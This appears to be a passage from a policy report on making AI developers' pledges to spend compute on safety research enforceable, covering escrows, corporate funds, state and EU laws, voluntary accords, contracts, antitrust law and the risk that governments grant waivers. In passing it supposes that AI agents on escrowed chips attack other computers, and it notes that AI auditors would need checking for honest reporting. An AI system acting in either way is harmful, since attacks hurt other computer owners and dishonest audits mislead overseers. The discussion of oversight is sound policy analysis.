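Emergency exceptions are another weak point. Suppose the developer borrows 10,000 escrowed chips for six months to keep essential services running. If its total compute is tripling each year, it has to return about 17,300 chips to restore the escrow's original share of the total. Even that doesn't replace the six months of research lost at the start of crunch time, when there was still time to use the results.

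Someone may need to stop the escrowed chips in an emergency, for example if the AI agents running on them attack other computers. The contract can let the developer switch the chips off but not use them for anything else. A false alarm would then interrupt safety research without freeing any chips for capabilities research. The developer might still switch the chips off to stop an embarrassing experiment, so the trustee should be able to restart them after an outside safety check.

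The developer can also leave the escrow alone and cut its own safety budget by a matching amount. Requiring it to devote a minimum share of its own resources to safety would limit this substitution, but an auditor would then have to decide which internal work counts as safety research. The trustee could also reserve its chips for work that developers can't credibly do themselves, such as independent tests of their models. The escrow would then replace less of the developer's own safety spending, though the developer could still cut its internal testing.

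### Nvidia's pledge to British researchers

Two announcements in October 2026 resemble parts of an escrow. On October 14, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing worth $50 million a year for five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Researchers are to receive access through British cloud companies that work with Nvidia. Most of the computing will go to the wider research community and the rest to Imperial College London and two laboratories, one led by Oxford and the other by University College London.

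The pledge has a fixed amount, a purpose and a yearly schedule, which is more than OpenAI's 2023 announcement had. The users also work outside the companies racing to build frontier AI. But when Nvidia announced the pledge, it had not yet agreed on the providers, the technical design or the commercial terms. It classed its statements about the value, timing and delivery of the computing as forward-looking, meaning that the results may differ.

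Nvidia promised a dollar amount of compute access rather than a set number of chips, so the donation would provide less compute if rental prices rose. The amount doesn't grow with the industry, and no trigger would concentrate it at crunch time. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone spent $50 million on computing and infrastructure about every 20 hours.

The pledge also includes no right to use frontier developers' private models. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* points out that Britain is not home to any major AI developer, so researchers there would have to arrange access with companies abroad. The planned work on the security of open models needs no such access and may suit the donation better. The donated computing takes no chips away from developers' capabilities research and does not require any developer to change its safety share.

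### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Four days later, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would receive 5 percent of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a baseline. After the company went public, UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying a TechCrunch report, stated that the fund had received its shares, worth about $80 billion. It gave the baseline as the offer price of $83 a share, so the first 50 percent increase would be reached at about $124.50 a share.

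Shares avoid some of the dilution that affects chips. A 5 percent stake in a company stays at 5 percent as the company's computing grows, unless it issues more shares, and the stake may rise in value when computing becomes more expensive. The additions also tie the fund's size to the company's growth, as top-ups would for an escrow.

But the board can decline to make the additions, and the wording allows two schedules. If Anthropic's value quadruples, measuring each 50 percent increase from the original baseline gives six additions, totaling 17 percent. Measuring each increase from the previous threshold gives three, totaling 11 percent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported in October that Anthropic would disclose the thresholds and the fund's governance in the coming months.

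Anthropic also owns the fund outright, through a limited liability company, a form it chose because it makes switching between kinds of giving easier. An escrow needs a holder that the developer doesn't own. Anthropic's board has an unusual safeguard in the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors, according to Zinner. But those directors would be deciding whether to use shares for the public while also running a company that is racing its competitors. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* quotes the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who expects the real test of Anthropic's mission to come when public benefit "becomes costly".

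A more basic obstacle is that Anthropic describes the fund as a way to do things other than AI safety research, such as making large donations to nonprofits or paying particular groups of people. The company keeps safety research in-house because that research has commercial as well as public value. The fund could still give money to a safety organization, but the announcement doesn't require it to and doesn't reserve any chips. The only firm restriction on spending is that the fund's shares won't pay for lobbying or political giving.

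Employees' donations may be a more likely source of money for outside chips. UA.News relays TechCrunch's estimate that employees may have pledged shares worth about $23 billion and that the company could add about $53 billion in matching contributions. Interviews suggested that much of this would go to AI safety research and organizations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with donations. The amounts depend on the share price and on employees keeping their pledges. Some of the money may also stay in accounts until donors recommend a use for it. A foundation that received it early enough could buy chips and rent them out as Cotra suggests, but it would still need a developer's agreement to run the best models on them.

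## Enforcement by law, contract and agreement among rivals

A foundation with its own chips can add safety research, but it can't stop a developer from racing. An escrow or an independent authority restrains one developer but not its rivals. A law or an agreement among developers can restrain them all at once, which changes the value of keeping a promise.

In the running example, the developer's payoff on the day depends on what its close rival does.

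| | Rival does not redirect | Rival redirects too |
|---|---|---|
| Developer redirects | 45 − 9 = 36 | 60 − 9 = 51 |
| Developer does not redirect | 60 − 18 = 42 | 75 − 18 = 57 |

If both redirect their labor, the developer gets 51, compared with 42 if neither does. Even if nobody gives it credit for obeying, this is more than the 46 it could reach by binding itself alone.

But the developer gains 6 by evading the rule whether or not its rival obeys, so the penalty has to be as large as before. An executive can sincerely ask the government for a mandatory rule and still run a company that would break it if nobody checked.

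The rule also has to cover the close rival. If the rival is in a country without such a rule, the developer that obeys gets 36.

### State laws and the EU's AI Act

California's SB 53 comes closest to making a published safety plan binding. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and the state's attorney general enforces it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

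Under SB 53, the attorney general could fine a developer that wrote a safety share into its framework and then missed it. But the law doesn't require a framework to include one. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a careful company would revise its promise before breaking it.

The fine is also small. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every 24 minutes. Even if a court counted each day as a separate violation, fines for a year-long breach would total at most $365 million, less than 2 percent of what Anthropic would spend on computing and infrastructure in a year at that rate.

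Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million while amending the bill, according to another analysis by the California Legislature. They also exempted risk assessments of models that developers use internally from public disclosure. The state's Office of Emergency Services gets confidential summaries instead. The public would therefore learn least about internal models, which may be the most important ones at crunch time.

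SB 53 protects employees who report problems to the attorney general or federal authorities. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can bring their own lawsuits. But that right covers only the retaliation, and an employee can't sue to make the company deliver the compute it promised.

New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws of their own. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. None of the three states sets a share of AI research labor that must go to safety.

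The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in revenue could owe €1.5 billion. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and several leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Signatories write a safety framework and commit to following it. Under the code, the people responsible for these risks should have "appropriate" resources, including computing, but the code gives no figure, so it would be hard to derive from it a duty to devote 30 percent of research compute to safety. The Act also largely exempts research on models before they reach the market, so it may not cover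 a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

California may soon go further. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must register with the state and have no interest that would impair their objectivity. Auditors can also apply for a government credential as an "independent verification organization". The laws don't require any company to hire an auditor, but an audit can reduce a company's legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Nine days later, Newsom ordered the state to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing credentialed verifiers inside frontier companies.

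On November 18 California published recommendations for new legislation. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents them as next steps toward mandatory standards and oversight. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. The legislature has not yet acted on them. *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

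### A voluntary accord and evaluators inside the companies

The US federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results.

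In December the White House announced dates for these steps. The companies are to form their teams and hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They will aim to hold the first board committee reviews by then too, according to a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

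Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The Accord could still matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If most developers published safety shares of around 20 percent, a developer at 5 percent would find it harder to defend its conduct after an accident. The Accord creates no such expectation because it doesn't specify a share.

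Existing consumer law might cover a broken pledge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, and it has long treated broken promises about privacy as deceptive. But it would have to show that a promise about safety research mattered to customers, and few of them choose a chatbot based on how its maker allocates its chips. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how liability law applies to AI companies and is due to report around the beginning of February 2027.

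Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond the Accord in one respect when they pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. An evaluator who could see how the chips were being used would make a breach much harder to hide. In the running example, raising the chance of detection from 10 to 60 percent would lower the necessary penalty from 60 units to 10. But an evaluator who can only write reports doesn't impose any of that penalty, and a company that invited her can also ask her to leave. A law requiring her presence would at least stop the company from sending her away.

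Companies have so far limited evaluators' access partly to protect trade secrets. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI auditors could help, because a company can shut down a copy of an AI system and erase its memory after the audit. Someone would still have to make sure that the auditing system reported honestly, particularly if the audited company had built it.

### Who could sue over a broken pledge

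A public pledge is usually not a contract, because nobody gave the company anything in exchange for it. US courts sometimes enforce a promise on which someone reasonably relied, so a researcher who turned down another job because of the pledge might recover her losses, which would be something like the difference in salary. But a court is unlikely to order the company to run her experiments.

Stockholders can sue over misleading statements, but a promise about the future is generally misleading only if the company didn't mean it or knew of facts that undermined it. Fraud law therefore offers little help against a promise that was sincere but time-inconsistent. Stockholders may also have made money from the breach.

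Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to the public mission if together they hold 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million. Many of Anthropic's safety-minded employees could together meet the $2 million threshold. They would probably lose such a suit, because courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a personal conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved the decision.

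A written contract could do more if one of the parties insisted on a safety share. But the usual remedy for a breach is compensation for the other party's loss, and US courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed payment far larger than any plausible loss. In the running example, if the chance of detection is 30 percent, the payment must exceed 20 units to deter a breach. A bank that buys AI services loses almost nothing if the developer cuts its safety research, so a court might strike out such a payment to the bank. A government acting for the public could cite the 51 units of expected harm to people outside the company to justify one.

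An investor could enforce the promise without suing by paying in installments, each due only after an auditor confirms that the developer is devoting the promised share of its AI research labor to safety. A developer that broke the promise would not receive the next installment. But investors share in the developer's gain from breaking the promise, so they have reason to pay without the auditor's confirmation. A large customer could reserve the right to cancel its contract if the developer broke the promise, but by canceling it would lose a service it needs.

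The US government is the most promising buyer for this purpose. If a supplier falsely certifies that it has met an important condition of a federal contract, the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses. Private citizens can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, so an engineer who knew her employer had inflated its safety share would have a strong incentive to come forward.

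However, a government that buys AI also wants the best AI. In February, the US defense secretary gave Anthropic an ultimatum to loosen its limits on military use, and a buyer with that priority might not insist on moving labor away from capabilities research.

### Antitrust and agreements among rivals

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that companies could agree by contract to spend perhaps half their compute on safety, so that none would fall behind. Cotra replied that this contract would probably run into serious antitrust problems.

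US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and competition includes research. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the major American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The case settled without a trial. A court might see an agreement to slow capabilities research as similar to the carmakers' agreement, and a good purpose may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures.

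The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures limited protection from antitrust law, which two developers could use for a shared safety laboratory. It generally doesn't protect an agreement that restricts the research each member does on its own. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and a company sued for following one can use the approval as a defense. Such an agreement could set a common safety share, but only if the president were willing to approve it. Congress could also write a new exemption, as Wiblin proposed, and rivals can generally lobby for one together without breaking antitrust law.

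The current antitrust enforcers seem unlikely to encourage a safety agreement among rivals. Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition. His concern is reasonable, since leading developers could use a safety agreement to share information about prices or keep out a newcomer. An agreement that covered only the safety share, and not prices, products or customers, would limit this danger. Letting each company leave on short notice would worry the enforcers less, but it would also do less to prevent reneging.

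### Voluntary agreements with punishment

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines when rivals would choose to join a safety agreement. It uses a mathematical version of the kind of race that Fernández Domingos and Han later tested with volunteers. Two teams need about 100 steps to reach a prize of 10,000. As in that experiment, a safe team takes one step per round, while an unsafe team takes 1.5 but may lose everything it wins. The unsafe team also saves the cost of precautions.

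If the chance of disaster is 50 percent and we ignore the small sums that teams earn along the way, two safe teams get an average of 50 each per round, and two unsafe teams get 37.5 each. An unsafe team racing a safe one gets 75, while the safe team gets nothing. Each team therefore gets more by being unsafe, whatever the other does, even though both would get more if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

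Let s be the speed of an unsafe team relative to a safe one. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when the chance of disaster exceeds

1 − 1/s

In the model, teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Unsafe development still spreads through the population until the chance of disaster exceeds

1 − 1/(3s)

When s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between the two, competition leads teams to a result that is worse for all of them. Below 33 percent, teams do better by taking the risk, so a regulator who punished every unsafe team would make them worse off. A regulator often can't tell in advance whether a new technology is above or below 33 percent.

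Han and colleagues therefore let teams decide whether to commit. Before the race, each team can offer to develop safely, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A team that refuses can take risks without punishment. If a team commits and then develops unsafely, either its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A rival that does this also loses some of its own speed.

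They found that these commitments led to better results than punishing all unsafe development. Where the risk was low, teams remained free to take it. Where competition pushes teams to take too much risk, more of them developed safely than under punishment alone. Teams willing to commit develop safely only if their partner also commits. A team that refuses therefore faces an unsafe rival and gets a payoff of 37.5, compared with 50 when both teams commit and keep their word.

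The result supports making a developer's pledge conditional on its rivals' pledges, but a real agreement would face harder conditions. In the model, 100 teams learn by imitation, whereas a handful of AI developers may go through crunch time only once. Punishers in the model see what their partner did in the previous round and can slow it down. Real developers can't see each other's compute records or slow each other's research, so they would need an auditor to report breaches and somebody able to respond, for example by holding back a shipment of chips.

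The model also counts a disaster as a loss only to the team that caused it. If a disaster would harm everyone, some risks that benefit both teams would still be bad for the public, and a system that lets companies opt out would allow those risks.

### Minimum shares for safety and customers

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. That plan begins with international coordination. The project's August proposals are for the US government alone, and the project thinks the government could start on them with almost no preparation.

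The simplest proposal is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring developers to use all their compute to serve customers. The proposal closest to a reallocation pledge is the one mentioned earlier, which would require developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. Companies could donate the safety compute to outside nonprofits instead of using it themselves.

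The 70 percent minimum is fairly easy to check, because an auditor can see whether a job answers a request from a paying customer. But a developer could get around the minimum by having an outside company generate training data and send it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar developers from buying data generated by outside AI and from training on any data they retain from serving customers.

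*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for internal research and development. It argues that taxes on AI use, bans on new data centers and six-month pauses in training all have significant drawbacks. But if safety research counted toward the total, a company that reached the cap would have to choose between safety and capabilities under the same crunch-time pressures. A cap would therefore need to be combined with a minimum amount of compute for safety research.

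IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources toward customers and new applications, or toward research that makes automation safer. In the running example, an incentive to redirect would have to be worth more than 6 to the developer. If the developer could choose between the two options, it would probably move its chips to paying customers, and the safety share might not rise.

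The AI Futures Project also considers a rule that would let developers use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would have the greatest effect when progress was fastest. But safety researchers would also have to use older models unless the rule exempted their work, and an exemption would again require someone to define safety research.

In the long run, the project prefers a limit on risk itself. Several independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's operations, and the government might require each company to stay below a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. Three companies at that limit would create a total risk of about 42 percent over 18 months, which shows how dangerous the project expects this period to be. A developer could meet the limit by moving labor to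 safety, but only if that labor reduced the risk. However, the estimates would depend on judgment, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked, whereas a minimum share for safety work would apply to every company alike.

### Who decides what counts as safety

Cotra doubts that a legal minimum would be easy to enforce. If a law required companies to spend half their compute on safety, somebody would have to decide what counts as safety, perhaps by asking every team leader what the team was doing. She thinks this would take regulators with deep technical understanding, whom governments mostly don't have.

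The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors check whether the company has published the work, instead of whether it is safety research. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would need much less judgment to compare a list of jobs with a list of publications than to classify each experiment.

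Publishing everything would make some safety research less useful. Developers wouldn't want to test their newest systems in experiments that revealed how they worked, so researchers might study models that nobody uses. The project would exempt code that reveals a model's architecture from publication and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions, as long as any progress on capabilities became public. Each exception would require some of the judgment that publication was meant to avoid.

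The rule also doesn't stop a company from running pointless evaluations and publishing the results. But outsiders could see that the results were pointless, which might embarrass the company and help a regulator tighten the rule.

The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum safety share of about 5 percent, low enough that it would do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities work. The government would raise the minimum to 25 percent after adjusting the rules to produce real safety progress. Starting low would also give regulators time to acquire the expertise that Cotra says they lack. If crunch time lasts less than a year, this trial stage has to begin well before it.

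As an alternative to publication, auditors could confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company gained from any resulting capabilities insights. The government would then adjust the minimum to account for that gain. Companies could keep their secrets, but the auditors would need to be even more capable than those Cotra had in mind.

### Governments can renege too

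A law is reliable only if the government will enforce it. A government racing another country may prefer a strict rule today but want to waive it at crunch time, for the same reasons a developer would. The AI Futures Project openly accepts this. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US developers stopped, and it reassures skeptics that the United States could speed up again if China came close to dominance.

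That reassurance makes the law easier to pass but makes its penalty less credible. Suppose the penalty for breaking the pledge is 10 and detection is certain. If the developer thinks the chance of a waiver is above 40 percent, the expected penalty falls below 6 and no longer deters a breach.

Developers who expect a waiver would also prepare for it. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might use a pause to generate training data for later. A company that had done so would be ready to move fast as soon as the government relented, which would make relenting more attractive. Similarly, in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, people build houses there because they expect the government to protect them once the houses exist.

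The European Union has already postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. A law that came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of these rules were due to apply, delayed them until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Officials had a good reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. But European governments had also worried that the rules would hold their companies back, and it is hard to tell how much each reason contributed.

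Legislators can make the rule harder to waive. They could require a public vote before any reduction in the safety share, or have each reduction expire after a month unless they renew it. They could also give several bodies the right to enforce the rule, so that no single official could release a company from it. State attorneys general already provide some of this protection, because the president can't order them to drop a case. But Congress can override state law, and a state whose economy depends on AI companies has reason to be lenient.

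An agreement between countries would weaken the main excuse for a waiver. If China limited its developers too, the United States would lose less by enforcing its own rule, and either side could make its promise conditional on the other's. The AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could gain years or even decades, compared with about one year for a domestic rule. An agreement would also leave both countries with large stocks of chips they weren't using for capabilities research. If it collapsed, they could use those chips to start a very fast race, so the project's July plan includes what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".
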